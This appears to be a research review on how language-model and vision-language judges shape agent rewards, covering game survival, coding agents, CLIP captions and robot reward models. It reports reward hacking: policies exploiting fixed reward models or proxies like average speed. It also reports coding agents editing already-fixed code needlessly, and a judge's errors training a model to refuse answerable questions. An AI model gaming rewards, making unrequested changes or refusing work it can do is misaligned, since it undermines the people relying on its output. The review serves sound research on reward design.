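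However, the indirect incentive depends on a supply of new messages, which shrinks as messages repeat and their counts rise. In a place the agent already knows well, most messages have appeared many times, so staying alive earns little reward, and so does eating to stay alive. We should therefore expect the cube to do the most damage in stable, familiar settings such as a household, where upkeep is much of the work. Nobody has tested this prediction, and NetHack is a poor place to test it because it builds a new dungeon for every game.

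### Which survival acts did a model suggest in Crafter?

ELLM, the method of Du and colleagues, rewards the agent when a caption of what it has just done resembles a goal generated by the language model Codex. It therefore rewards survival only if Codex generates goals related to survival.

The prompt listed eight verbs that the model could use: sleep, eat, attack, chop, drink, place, make and mine. Sleep, eat and drink are survival acts, so the designers had already included upkeep, but they left out waiting. The agent could choose to do nothing, but the list did not include that option, and the designers instructed the model to use only valid actions.

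The prompt also contained two worked examples with seven suggestions in all, including "eat plant" and "drink water". All seven were among the 15 different sensible suggestions that the model produced during the experiment. The model therefore did propose eating and drinking, although it may have copied them from the examples. Sleeping was not in the examples, and Du and colleagues do not report how often the model suggested it. They do report that the model never suggested making a wooden pickaxe, a milestone the player must reach before mining stone. This counts against the idea that the model simply preferred milestones to maintenance.

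The prompt called the player "hungry" whenever the food level was below its maximum of 9, so it used the same word for a player slightly below the maximum and one close to starvation. Even a model with excellent judgment could not have treated eating as more urgent in the second case.

ELLM rewarded each goal only once per episode, so a second drink earned no reward however thirsty the player was. When the researchers removed this limit, the agent learned only to repeat a few easy goals. One of their later tests required chopping four trees in a row, which they expected the limit to have discouraged. With a new reward for the task, agents that used ELLM's earlier training still had some success on it, as they did on all seven of the later tasks. An agent can apparently repeat a skill it has practiced once per episode if another reward encourages the repetition.

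The rewards also favored some pointless activity over rest. The agent could earn a reward by trying a suggested action in front of the right object, but never by standing still. Only 16 percent of the suggestions made no sense, such as mining grass or attacking a plant, but about 32 percent of the goals that earned a reward were nonsensical.

ELLM's agents unlocked about six achievements per episode. Agents rewarded only for novelty unlocked fewer than three, and an agent given exact rewards for every sensible goal unlocked nine. But an achievement counts only once per episode, so these figures don't measure how well the agents looked after themselves.

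### People score milestones too

The designers of tests for agents often leave out upkeep without any help from a language model, as when the researchers behind *OMNI* removed survival from Crafter. A recent example comes from Yi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *EviCraft*, a benchmark for language-model agents in Minecraft. One of its two tasks has the name "Survival". The agent works toward opening a portal to the End, the last region of the game, and passes up to 22 milestones on the way, from gathering wood to finding a buried stronghold. Each milestone has a fixed value between 10 and 300, and the score at any moment is

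S = the value of the highest milestone reached so far

A player who dies comes back to life and continues, so someone who has died ten times ends with the same score as someone who has never died, if both got equally far. Yi and colleagues also calculate a measure that rewards reaching milestones early. Dying lowers that score by delaying the player, and eating matters to the extent that it prevents delays.

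This is a sensible design for their question, which is whether agents can find hidden resources when their tools don't show where to look. But it means that an agent can get a high "Survival" score while surviving very poorly. It also complicates the case against language models, because a model that gives a large reward for the portal and none for eating would be doing roughly what people do when they write a scoring rule, and comparing the model's rewards with that rule would not reveal the neglect.

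Strong models can get far in survival games. In *GlyphBench*, Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues (2026) had language models play Craftax, a larger relative of Crafter with nine floors. GPT-6 Astra earned 51.4 percent of the maximum reward in a single exploratory run, compared with an average of 15.8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. A player probably can't get that far without looking after itself. But the total reward doesn't separate upkeep from progress, and it measures how a model plays, which may differ from what the model would reward in another agent.

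### Players that keep changing their answers

More evidence exists on how language models act than on how they judge waiting, and much of it suggests that they act needlessly. *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj, 2026) uses a game in which staying put is often the right move. In each round, 2 to 17 players each submit a number, and the group has 15 rounds to make the numbers add up to a hidden target. The players can't communicate. After each round, they learn only whether the total was too high or too low, and in half the games also by how much.

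Suppose three players' numbers add up to 30 less than the target. If each player adds 30, the total overshoots by 60, and if each then subtracts 60, it falls short by 120. They would hit the target at once if two kept their numbers and the third added 30. Human groups came closer to this, correcting about 77 percent of the error in each round on average, while the models' groups corrected 139 percent. In the largest groups, 19 percent of people kept the same number throughout a game when they knew the size of the error. None of the models' players did, and many changed their number in every round.

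The habit hurt performance in some conditions but not in others. When groups of two or three knew the size of the error, human groups needed 4.3 rounds on average and groups made up of a single model needed between 5.0 and 11.3. When players learned only the direction of the error, those single-model groups were all faster than the human ones. The models tested, which included DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, were also well behind current ones.

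Maini and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train a smaller model, Qwen2.5-14B, to keep its number. The reward was 0 if the model changed its number, and 1 if it kept the number and another model, GPT-4.1-mini, rated its reasoning for doing so as coherent. During training, the model went from almost never keeping its number to almost always keeping it. Groups of models from the middle of training often solved the most games, which makes sense because a group can't correct an error if none of its members change their numbers.

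The experiment shows that a reward can reduce the habit and that rewarding inaction can overcorrect it, but it does not show that a model judge would undervalue staying. The researchers suspect that models associate change with progress when they play. If so, models may do the same when they judge, but that is an inference.

### Fixing what is not broken

Doing nothing is sometimes the right choice for a coding agent. In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) gave agents 200 reports of bugs that had already been fixed. The right response was to leave the program unchanged, apart from tests and documentation. Across five models, including GPT-5.3 Codex and Gemini 3 Pro, the agents made unnecessary changes in 35 to 65 percent of cases.

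The instructions made a large difference. The table shows how often two of the models correctly left the code alone.

| Instruction | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| The bug report only | 65.0% | 60.5% |
| Edit the code to address the bug | 56.5% | 36.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, then address it | 65.5% | 47.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it or leave the code alone | 80.5% | 88.5% |

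Telling the agents to check for the bug did not help by itself. They improved when the instructions presented leaving the code alone as an acceptable result. Giving GPT-5.4 mini more time to reason made no significant difference.

Gloaguen and colleagues call this an action bias and suspect that it comes from training on tasks that nearly always require a change. In a follow-up, they gave the same two models 150 bugs for which a weaker model had written an inadequate fix, so the code still needed work. With only the bug report, Sonnet left the code alone in 71 percent of these cases and GPT-5.4 mini in 77 percent, which means they left broken code alone at least as often as working code. The more permissive instruction raised these figures to 81 and 94 percent. The bugs were difficult, and the agents fixed only about a quarter of them even when the inadequate patch was absent. Still, the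 results suggest that the agents had trouble telling when action was necessary, and a simple preference for action would not explain why they also left broken code alone.

Other work also suggests that agents are too ready to proceed. *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) replaced the task description with "xxxx" partway through an episode. The agents could ask for clarification, but they did not reliably stop acting. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) argues that agents are too ready to proceed because developers' evaluations treat an agent that proceeds as good and one that pauses as defective. If so, what developers measure and reward would explain this tendency without reporting bias.

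In at least one setting, the newest models make a different mistake, which is failing to go ahead when they already have enough information. In *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave models problems such as choosing an apartment for a group when one person's preferences were partly unknown. Sometimes the same apartment was best whatever that person preferred, so the model should have chosen it. In other cases the model needed to ask a question or propose relaxing a requirement. GPT-6 Astra made the right type of decision in 92.6 percent of 4,320 problems, and 303 of its 321 failures occurred when it already had enough information to go ahead. The same was true of 468 of Claude 5 Sonnet's 551 failures.

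This error can be described as too much action or too little, because the models took an unnecessary extra step, but that step was a pause. Much of the problem disappeared when the prompt spelled out what each response had to contain. On a separate set of paired problems, Astra went from getting both decisions right in 76.7 percent of pairs to 98.3 percent. Li and colleagues graded the answers with exact solvers, so we can't tell from the results which answers a model judge would have rated higher.

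### Models that prefer not to act

In moral dilemmas, however, chat models sometimes favor doing nothing. Omission bias is the tendency to judge harm from an action more harshly than equal harm from inaction. *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models for it on 218 pairs of questions, each pair about a single dilemma. In one pair, a driver has badly injured a deer. In the first version, a friend will put it down if the driver says so, and in the second, the friend will put it down unless the driver objects. Someone who thinks the deer should die should speak up in the first version and stay silent in the second. A model showed omission bias if it chose silence in both versions, because the deer would then live in the first and die in the second.

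The models showed omission bias in 6 to 55 percent of the pairs. In each of the three model families that allowed a comparison, the larger model showed it less often. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the lowest rate but chose to act in both versions 23 percent of the time, so it leaned toward intervention. These rates are higher than they would be for ordinary dilemmas, because Lee and colleagues selected cases in which different ethical theories disagreed. The average was about 30 percent in the selected cases and 17 percent in a random sample of the full collection.

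The earlier paper *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making* compared GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3 with a representative sample of 285 Americans. According to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, both people and models tended to prefer inaction, but the models did so more strongly and also had a systematic bias between "yes" and "no" that the people did not have.

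That second finding is a problem for the deer test. In both versions, doing nothing means answering "no", so a model that merely tends to say "no" would appear to have omission bias. Oh and Demberg (2025) found in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* that even relabeling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could change models' moral answers.

The evidence from moral dilemmas still rules out a universal preference for action, but it does not predict how a model would rate a player who rests. Resting harms nobody, so the model has no reason to be cautious about it. A model could plausibly advise against intervening in a dilemma and also rate an hour of rest in a game as wasted.

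### Few tests of judged waiting

Very few experiments have a model judge compare a correct wait with a needless action. The closest evidence is the "effort bias" described in *Aligning Agents via Planning*, but answering a question without a needless tool call is not the same as waiting.

Several training methods do reward restraint, but their designers decided beforehand when restraint was right. In *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026), a model judge determines whether an answer is an abstention, and abstaining receives a positive reward if the question came from a set marked as lacking necessary information. The GPT-4.1-mini judge in the number game had instructions to reward staying. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) instead tells its judge to favor helpful completion over refusal in borderline cases. Each judge followed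 a policy that people had written, so none of these methods tests which behavior a judge scores higher under neutral instructions.

A study of question answering shows how much a judge's blind spot could affect a model trained with it. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, carried out 814 training runs in which small models learned to answer questions or say "I don't know". One judge wrongly rejected 11 of the 12 correct answers about the capitals of former states. The model trained with that judge then refused to answer 98 percent of new questions of this kind. When the researchers blocked "I don't know" as an answer, the model got 94 percent of them right, so it still had the knowledge. The overall accuracy and abstention rates did not reveal the problem.

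In that case, the judge's mistake taught the model to hold back too much. The same process could make an agent rest too little if a judge gave low scores to a few sensible rests. The agent might stop resting even though it still could, while its average score looked normal. Nobody has tried this with an agent in a game, where resting too little would eventually have consequences the agent could learn from.

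## Do image-based rewards favor states that are easy to caption?

A reward computed from images can reward an event even when the game displays no message about it. But a vision-language model learned what pictures show from captions that people wrote. If those captions rarely distinguish two states, the model may reward both equally, even when only one completes the task.

### How captions shape the reward

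CLIP turns images and sentences into vectors, and its training is contrastive. The model receives a batch of captioned images, and the training makes each image's vector more similar to the vector of its own caption and less similar to those of the other captions. MineCLIP and CLIP4MC learned from Minecraft videos in much the same way. In the usual formula, the probability that the model matches image i to its own caption is

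P(caption i | image i) = exp(s_ii / τ) / Σ exp(s_ij / τ)

Here s_ij is the cosine similarity between image i and caption j, the sum runs over all captions in the batch, and τ controls how much small differences in similarity matter. Training pushes this probability toward 1.

Suppose an image shows a cat to the left of a dog, and the other captions in the batch are about a beach, a bus and a wedding. The model can find the right caption just by detecting a cat and a dog. Position would help only if the batch also contained a caption about a cat to the right of a dog. So the model may learn little about position even from captions that mention it, and it learns nothing about position from captions that don't.

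If an agent is rewarded for the similarity between a goal sentence and the current image, it searches for the images that best match the sentence, including images that no photographer has taken.

### Eight poses for a simulated robot

Rocamonde and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid on eight such sentences. For each sentence, they chose the version of the agent with the highest CLIP reward across four training runs, and one of the researchers watched 100 of its episodes. An episode counted as a success if the humanoid held the pose for at least 50 of the episode's 100 steps.

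| Goal: "a humanoid robot …" | Successful episodes |
|---|---|
| kneeling | 100% |
| seated down, meditating in the lotus position | 100% |
| standing up | 100% |
| standing up, with both arms raised | 100% |
| practicing gymnastics, doing the side splits | 100% |
| standing up with hands on hips | 64% |
| standing up on one leg | 0% |
| standing up, with its arms crossed | 0% |

People put their hands on their hips far more often than they do the splits. But someone who photographs the splits usually does so because of the pose and will probably name it in the caption. The results therefore fit the idea that these rewards work best for states that are easy to caption.

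These results also fit simpler explanations. Rocamonde and colleagues suspect that the robot may be physically unable to stand on one leg because its feet are round. The other two difficult poses look much like ordinary standing, and CLIP may not detect such small differences. Crossed arms also fit the caption explanation poorly, because they are a standard portrait pose with a standard name. Nobody has counted how often captions mention each of the eight poses.

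On average, CLIP is more accurate on concepts that appear more often in its training data. In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) counted how often 4,029 concepts, including objects, places and actions such as brushing teeth, appeared in both an image and its caption in large training collections. CLIP's accuracy on a concept rose roughly with the logarithm of this count, so going from 100 examples to 1,000 would help about as much as going from 100,000 to a million. The trend persisted when the researchers removed the 50 million training images most similar to the test images.

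The trend has many exceptions. *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?* (2024) lists 29 of the 1,000 categories in a standard image test that appeared fewer than ten times in a collection of 15 million captioned images. A CLIP model trained on that collection still recognized 12 of them at least half the time. It reached 100 percent on one that appeared only three times, although the count may have missed some captions. So a rarely captioned pose could still produce a good reward.

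### The same sentence in a different picture

In Rocamonde and colleagues' experiments, a simulated robot succeeded at kneeling in 36 percent of episodes with the simulator's original appearance. More realistic colors and textures raised this to 91 percent, and a better camera position raised it to 100 percent. The sentence describing the task stayed the same, so these gains can't be due to how often people write about kneeling. The researchers suspect that CLIP works better on realistic scenes because they resemble the pictures in its training data. People's choices about what to photograph and caption may therefore still matter, through how the scene looks.

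The robot always succeeded at kneeling with the largest version of CLIP and never with the three smaller ones. Two of the smaller versions were trained on the same collection of captioned images as the largest, so all three had the same captions about kneeling.

This jump conceals a more gradual improvement. The researchers also labeled images as kneeling or not kneeling and measured how far each model's rewards were from these labels:

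D = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

Here ρ is the correlation between the rewards and the labels. D is 0 if they agree perfectly and about 0.71 if they are uncorrelated. D fell steadily as the models grew, but only the largest model's reward was good enough for the agent to learn from.

### Removing what the goal does not mention

An image contains much that has nothing to do with the goal, such as the floor and the lighting. To reduce its influence, Rocamonde and colleagues added a second sentence, the baseline, which describes the scene without the goal. For kneeling, the baseline was "a humanoid robot". Let g, b and s be the vectors of the goal, the baseline and the current image, each scaled to length 1, and let L be the line through b and g. The new reward is

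reward = 1 − ½ ‖α proj(s) + (1 − α)s − g‖²

where proj(s) is the point on L closest to s, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer chooses. The formula is easier to understand if we split the distance from s to g into a part t along the line and a part d at right angles to it:

reward = 1 − ½ [t² + (1 − α)² d²]

With α = 0, this is the ordinary cosine similarity. With α = 1, only the position along the line matters. Suppose t is 0.6, and a change in lighting increases d from 0.8 to 1.0 while the pose stays the same. The ordinary reward drops from 0.50 to 0.32. With α = 0.5, it drops from 0.74 to about 0.70.

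The baseline brought the rewards for kneeling closer to the human labels, especially with smaller models. In a simple task where a car has to climb a hill, it also made the reward rise more smoothly toward the top, provided the hill had realistic textures. But it did not help with the three poses that the robot had failed to learn reliably. An α of 0.2 made little difference, and larger values made the results worse.

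We might expect this if CLIP barely distinguishes crossed arms from ordinary standing. The line runs between the vectors of two sentences, so it can isolate only differences that CLIP has learned to connect with words.

### What people leave out of captions

*Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* examines four kinds of information that people tend to omit from captions, and partly explains the omissions with Grice's rules of conversation. The caption "a cat left of a dog" gives one animal more importance than the other for no reason, and leaves it unclear whose left is meant. Counting six cats takes effort, and "a group of cats" is usually just as useful to the reader. There is no reason to mention that a picture contains no parrots. A caption for a picture of a boy throwing a ball doesn't need to say that the ball will come down, because everyone knows it will.

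The researchers searched for relevant phrases in LAION, a collection of about two billion images with text from the web, and then checked samples by hand. For example, they excluded "right of way" from their estimate because it doesn't describe an object's position. Only about 0.1 percent of the captions described a visible spatial relation.

They then had models choose the right caption for each image. Two people working together got every answer right. The table compares the share of each kind of information in LAION with the accuracy of five sizes of CLIP trained on it. The last column shows the best result from a group of more capable models. Most of their developers do not disclose the training data.

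| Kind of information | Share of LAION captions | Guessing | CLIP | Best of the more capable models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 0.1% | 25% | 26–31% | 98.5% |
| Negation | 0.1% | 25% | 12–13% | 64.7% |
| Number | 1.7% | 11% | 43–64% | 92.3% |
| Before or after | 0.2% | 50% | 52–59% | 97.0% |

On average, the open models tested scored 54 percentage points below people. CLIP did best on number, the most common of the four categories in its captions, but the counting images also came from LAION, which may have made that test easier. On position, the largest of the five CLIP models did worse than the smallest.

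Across 32 CLIP models, more data and larger networks did not improve performance on position or temporal order, and they helped only slightly with negation. They improved counting, but reaching human accuracy would have taken several orders of magnitude more computation. Adding captions translated from other languages did not help overall. Scale did help language models learn typical colors and helped CLIP recognize kneeling.

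Rarity may not fully explain the failures. A tenth of a percent of two billion captions is about two million, and the contrastive training described above does little to make a model learn from them. Other researchers attribute similar failures to this training and add deliberately confusing captions to each batch. The last column of the table also shows that the failures are not permanent. The tested models date from 2024 or earlier, and several were already nearly perfect on position, though not on negation.

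To check that people omit this information by choice, the researchers had workers caption the same 100 images under different instructions. One set, taken from an older caption collection, did not ask for any of the four kinds of information and told workers not to describe what might have happened earlier or later. Under these instructions, 2 percent of the captions contained a negation and 2 percent described something before or after the moment shown. When the instructions asked for both, the shares rose to 52 and 44 percent. Asking only for number and position increased mentions of both but had little effect on mentions of the order of events. Longer captions also lacked the kinds of information that people normally leave out.

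The researchers lacked the resources to train a model on a large collection of such captions, so they instead trained an existing model on 26,000 examples, 39 percent of which involved counting. Its counting accuracy rose to 54.4 percent, compared with 50.7 percent after the same amount of training with few counting examples. The gain is small, but it suggests that the kind of data matters as well as the amount.

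### Three goals that a similarity reward could miss

These results suggest how a CLIP reward would handle some ordinary household goals. The examples below are inferences, because the caption tests did not involve training agents.

Take "the cup is left of the plate". If g is the sentence's vector, the agent's advantage for putting the cup on the correct side is

g · (s_left − s_right)

where s_left and s_right are the vectors of the two possible images. CLIP's near-random choices on position suggest that this difference is small or unreliable. The agent would learn to bring a cup and a plate into view, and it would have little reason to prefer one side.

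The caption "Nothing was spilled" could give an agent more reward for spilling milk than for not spilling it. CLIP did worse than guessing on negation because it tended to ignore the word "not" and match the rest of the caption, so an image of spilled milk might match this caption best. The designer could write "a clean, dry table" instead, but then the agent would get the reward before doing anything. A single image also can't show whether the agent spilled the milk and wiped it up.

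Half-done states are difficult to score because many tasks have no recognizable halfway picture. A half-folded shirt may look more like a crumpled shirt than a folded one, so the reward might fall while the agent is making progress. Rocamonde and colleagues found a related problem in the car task. With the original plain graphics, the reward was highest roughly at the goal, the top of the hill, but it did not rise steadily along the way, and the agent never learned to get there.

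### Asking whether the task is complete

Newer reward models for robots usually watch a video and judge it against an instruction. Chen, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *TOPReward*, use an existing vision-language model for this without further training. The prompt contains the video so far and a statement that it shows a robot completing the task. The reward is the logarithm of the probability that the model's next word is "True":

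r = log P("True" | video so far, statement)

They also tried using the probability of the instruction's own words, but this worked less well. They suspect that the model gave a high probability to the names of anything visible. If the instruction was to peel an apple, the word "apple" would become likely as soon as an apple was in view, whether or not anyone had peeled it. That reward would favor a state that is easy to caption over the completed task, much like the Minecraft rewards that led agents to stare at animals.

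The question about completion depends much more on the instruction. For 150 successful videos, the average reward was −1.68 with the correct instruction and −5.04 with an instruction from another task. These averages correspond to typical probabilities of about 0.19 and 0.006. However, a video of the wrong task usually shows the wrong objects or actions, so this comparison doesn't test whether the model can detect a cup on the wrong side of a plate.

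Chen and colleagues also used the rewards to give more weight to the useful parts of human demonstrations when training a real robot arm. This improved its results on all six tasks. For example, the robot put a doll in a box in all 10 attempts, compared with 7 when trained on the same demonstrations without the weights. They warn that the method may still be unreliable for small objects and precise alignment.

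### Missing words and missing failures

Robot data also contains few failed attempts, because people usually record robots to teach other robots by example. Open X-Embodiment, for instance, contains about a million demonstrations from 22 kinds of robot. If all the videos in a training set show success, a reward model can get every answer right by ignoring what the videos show and giving each one the top score.

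This gap differs from the omissions in captions. An event can be missing from the training data because nobody kept a recording of it, or because nobody described it in the recording's caption. Suppose robots drop 1,000 cups and place another 1,000 slightly to the wrong side. People keep 2 percent of the videos of drops and describe the drop in 90 percent of those. They keep 90 percent of the videos of misplaced cups but mention the position in only 2 percent of those. That leaves 18 described examples of each. If annotators described everything in the videos that were kept, there would be 900 examples of misplaced cups but still only 20 of drops. Better captions would therefore fix the shortage of misplaced-cup examples, but getting more examples of drops would require more recordings of them.

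In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) turned recordings of success into examples of failure by keeping the video and changing the instruction. A video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot, for example, became a complete failure for "clean the pot" and a partial success for putting the pepper on a shelf. They also cut videos short so that the robot appeared to stop partway through the task. Another model checked the examples, which were scored from 1 for no progress to 5 for complete success.

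The paper reports 54,135 generated examples, but this is also the combined size of its training, validation and test sets. Those sets include original recordings, so the number of newly created examples must be smaller.

Lee and colleagues tested 22 models on 2,831 examples that people had checked. Their own 8-billion-parameter model was off by 0.67 points on average, compared with 0.69 for GPT-5 mini, 0.81 for GPT-5 and 0.85 for Gemini 3 Pro. They then used their model to train a real robot arm on two tasks, with 20 test attempts for each result.

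| Source of the reward | Move a toy monkey onto a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward | 50% | 80% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |

Removing the created failures from training raised the average error of a smaller version of the model from 0.85 to 1.45. But the benchmark contains failures created in the same way, so part of this difference may come from familiarity with the format. On the part of the benchmark made up of real robot attempts, including natural failures, the version trained without created failures did just as well (0.80, compared with 0.81). That version had learned from other real failures on the same type of robot, so this comparison doesn't show how well created failures can replace real ones.

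### Drops and wrong destinations

A later test uses only natural failures. In *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) review 114 methods and test 27 reward models on 1,117 videos of real robots attempting 52 tasks. Annotators marked when the robot completed or undid each part of a task.

The best models were good at judging whole attempts. When GPT-6.1 Sol scored several attempts at the same task, it gave the most complete attempt the highest score 85 percent of the time, compared with 44 percent for a random choice. Of the tenth of all attempts that RoboReward scored highest, 93 percent were fully complete, compared with 47 percent of a random selection. TOPReward did much worse, ranking the most complete attempt first only 38 percent of the time.

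Judging progress from moment to moment was harder. A common measure checks whether scores rise during a successful video, but scores that simply increase with time, regardless of what the video shows, get a perfect result. TOPReward had scored 0.94 out of 1 on a measure of this kind in Chen and colleagues' tests. RoboReward also scored well on this kind of measure but detected the fewest setbacks of any specialized model, partly because its five grades are too coarse to register most changes. In one video, a robot putting books back knocked over the shelf. Scores from five of the nine models shown for this video fell almost to zero, but scores from two ended higher than before the accident.

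The type of setback also mattered. General-purpose models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, reported a loss of progress clearly more often after drops and failed releases than at other moments, but hardly more often after the robot put an object in the wrong place. Liang and colleagues explain that a drop looks like a setback, while a wrong placement looks like progress unless the model checks the destination against the instruction.

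This result comes closest to showing a salience skew in current image-based rewards. The models detected conspicuous drops but missed wrong placements, which often differ from success only in the kind of spatial relation that people leave out of captions. But the test does not identify the cause. A model can recognize a drop from the movement alone, but to recognize a wrong placement it must also use the instruction. The videos also included only 54 setbacks from wrong placements, compared with 704 from drops and failed releases.

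Artificial examples of failure may not solve this problem. Liang and colleagues note that changing the instruction teaches a model to tell one task from another, but when an object is put in the wrong place, the instruction stays the same and one relation in the scene changes. Another common method is to play a video backward, but this doesn't look like a real accident, such as dropping an object, because real accidents happen forward in time.

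### When the camera misses the result

More than a third of the videos in this test did not show enough to judge the task fully, and 22 of them did not show the task at all. When the models compared two moments from these videos, six of the seven general-purpose models still reported progress in 55 to 99 percent of cases. The prompt allowed only "closer" or "further" as answers, which explains some of these reports. When the models could score the whole sequence, they mostly left their scores unchanged. GPT-6.1 Sol judged changes in progress more accurately with several camera views than with one.

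*RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) considers only whether the robot has succeeded by the end. The model receives ten evenly spaced frames and, when available, the final image from other cameras. On 268 new attempts by a type of robot included in its training, its accuracy, averaged across successes and failures, was 95.2 percent. On 459 attempts from unfamiliar laboratories and robots, it was 78.2 percent, slightly below the 79.4 percent of the model it was built from. The extra training therefore helped with familiar robots but not with new settings.

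Chen also warns that ten frames can miss a brief event such as a spill, so a reward that uses video may still fail to detect whether "nothing was spilled". A human annotator could not clearly judge 65 of a separate set of 200 videos that robot users had shared online, and the accuracy figures exclude those 65. Nobody has yet trained a robot with RoboJev's judgments as the reward.

A reward model's errors matter much more in training than in sorting finished videos, because the agent can learn to produce the cases that the model misjudges. Liang and colleagues cite an experiment called *CriticHack*, in which training a robot policy against a fixed reward model could increase both successful attempts and attempts with the wrong object.

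## How can the skew be measured and corrected?

Few of the experiments so far were designed to detect a salience skew, so a preference for striking events could also have come from the prompt, the length of the captions or the game itself. An audit could rule out most of these explanations by having the judge compare outcomes that are equally valuable for the task but differ in how readily people would comment on them. A judge with no skew would choose each kind about half the time.

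### Comparing outcomes of equal value

The hard part is making sure that two outcomes are worth the same. In Crafter, researchers could save the game just after the player wins a fight and again just after it drinks water. They could then run the same trained agent many times from each point and keep the pair if the average returns were about equal. People who don't know the goal could rate how striking each outcome is. The two captions should have the same length and format, and the judge should see each pair in both orders.

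This takes many runs. If the return has a standard deviation of 3 achievements between runs, 200 runs from each point would give the difference in value to within about 0.6 of an achievement. Comparing 100 pairs of points would then take 40,000 runs, which is feasible in a simple game but not with a real robot. The values also depend on which agent continues the game, since a nearby cow is worth little to an agent that has never learned to eat.

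In an invented example, the judge sees 100 pairs in both orders and chooses the salient outcome in 130 of 200 choices, or 65 percent. The usual 95 percent interval is

p ± 1.96 √(p(1 − p) / n) = 0.65 ± 0.066

or about 58 to 72 percent, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The formula assumes 200 independent choices. If the judge gave the same answer in both orders every time, there would really be only 100, and the interval would widen to about 56 to 74 percent. A Bradley-Terry reward model fitted to these choices would give the salient outcomes about 0.62 more reward on average, although they are worth no more.

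A score of 50 percent in the audit would not necessarily show that the judge is unbiased, because a judge that always picked the second option would also score exactly 50 percent. Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, had a small vision-language model compare images from four simulated robot tasks in both orders, and at least 80 percent of its answers favored the second image. The audit should therefore also report how often the judge picks the same outcome when the order is reversed, and include some pairs in which one outcome is clearly better.

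### Does the reward predict success?

The audit covers only selected pairs, so researchers should also check whether higher rewards in ordinary play predict later success at the task. This check needs a baseline, because an agent that survives longer collects more rewards and may also be more likely to succeed. Researchers could follow *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), which compares agents' stated confidence with predictions based only on position in the episode and output length. If a language-model reward predicts success no better than these baseline predictions, it adds little information.

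Individual rewards can look reasonable and still add up to the wrong total, as when a busy failure earns more than a quiet success. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) introduced a measure for whole runs called the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. People say which of two runs they prefer, and researchers check which one has the higher return. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) gives the formula as

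(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs that the reward and people order the same way, and Q is the number they order in opposite ways. X is the number of pairs that only the reward ties, and Y is the number that only people tie. If the reward orders 70 pairs as people do, reverses 20 and ties 10, and people tie none, the coefficient is 50 / √(100 × 90), or about 0.53. The coefficient ranges from −1 for full disagreement to 1 for full agreement.

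A strong correlation between a reward and the true objective can disappear once an agent starts to pursue the reward. In a traffic example from *Correlated Proxies* (2024), higher average speed correlates with shorter commutes in ordinary driving, but a policy trained on speed did worse on the true objective than typical human driving. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) point out in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* that blocking the on-ramps can raise average speed. Similarly, kills may correlate with success among ordinary NetHack players but not in an agent that seeks out fights. Researchers therefore need to repeat the check on the trained agent's behavior.

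*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) describes a safeguard that keeps the trained policy close to the policy on which researchers measured the correlation. This limits how far the agent can exploit the reward, but if the original policy neglected upkeep, the trained one probably will too.

### Describing the quiet steps

The captions are the earliest place to correct the skew. A program that can read the game state can describe every step, including steps where the game displays nothing. For example, a caption might read "Food 8 of 9, water 7 of 9, full health, no enemy nearby, no change in 20 steps." The judge can then reward the player for staying safe.

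In the earlier invented example of fights and meals, full captions would reduce the advantage of fighting from 20:1 to 4:1. The remaining gap comes from the judge.

Someone still has to decide which dangers to mention, because a description can't list everything that didn't happen at each step. Müller and Kudenko warn that translating low-level states into text takes considerable manual work and can be hard to do accurately. Zheng and colleagues suggest using a captioning model in environments without text, but such a model may omit the same things as the people who wrote its training captions.

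Full captions also take more work to judge. Zheng and colleagues' system needed few labels because NetHack's messages repeat. Captions with exact numbers rarely repeat, so a lookup table of stored labels would miss most of them. A trained classifier should do better, since one still worked in NetHack when the researchers kept only 1 percent of the labels, while the lookup table did much worse.

Dividing rewards by message counts would fail too, because "food 8" and "food 7" would count as different messages. The designer would have to count kinds of event instead.

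### Asking about the goal

The next correction is to ask the judge a narrower question. "Which description is better?" leaves "better" undefined, so the judge may pick the more striking description. A narrower question is "Which state is closer to completing the task?" *Navigating Noisy Feedback* (Lin, Shi and colleagues, 2024) tested this question on consecutive states in small grid worlds, where an agent had to reach a goal and sometimes unlock doors. GPT-4 was right in at least 98 percent of cases and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 in 54 to 69 percent. Agents trained on single answers from the weaker models failed to learn either task with locked doors.

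Lin and colleagues rewarded the agent with the difference between the scores of successive states. If a judge keeps changing its answer about two states, their fitted scores get closer and the reward approaches zero. This filters out inconsistent answers, but a consistent skew still produces a large reward.

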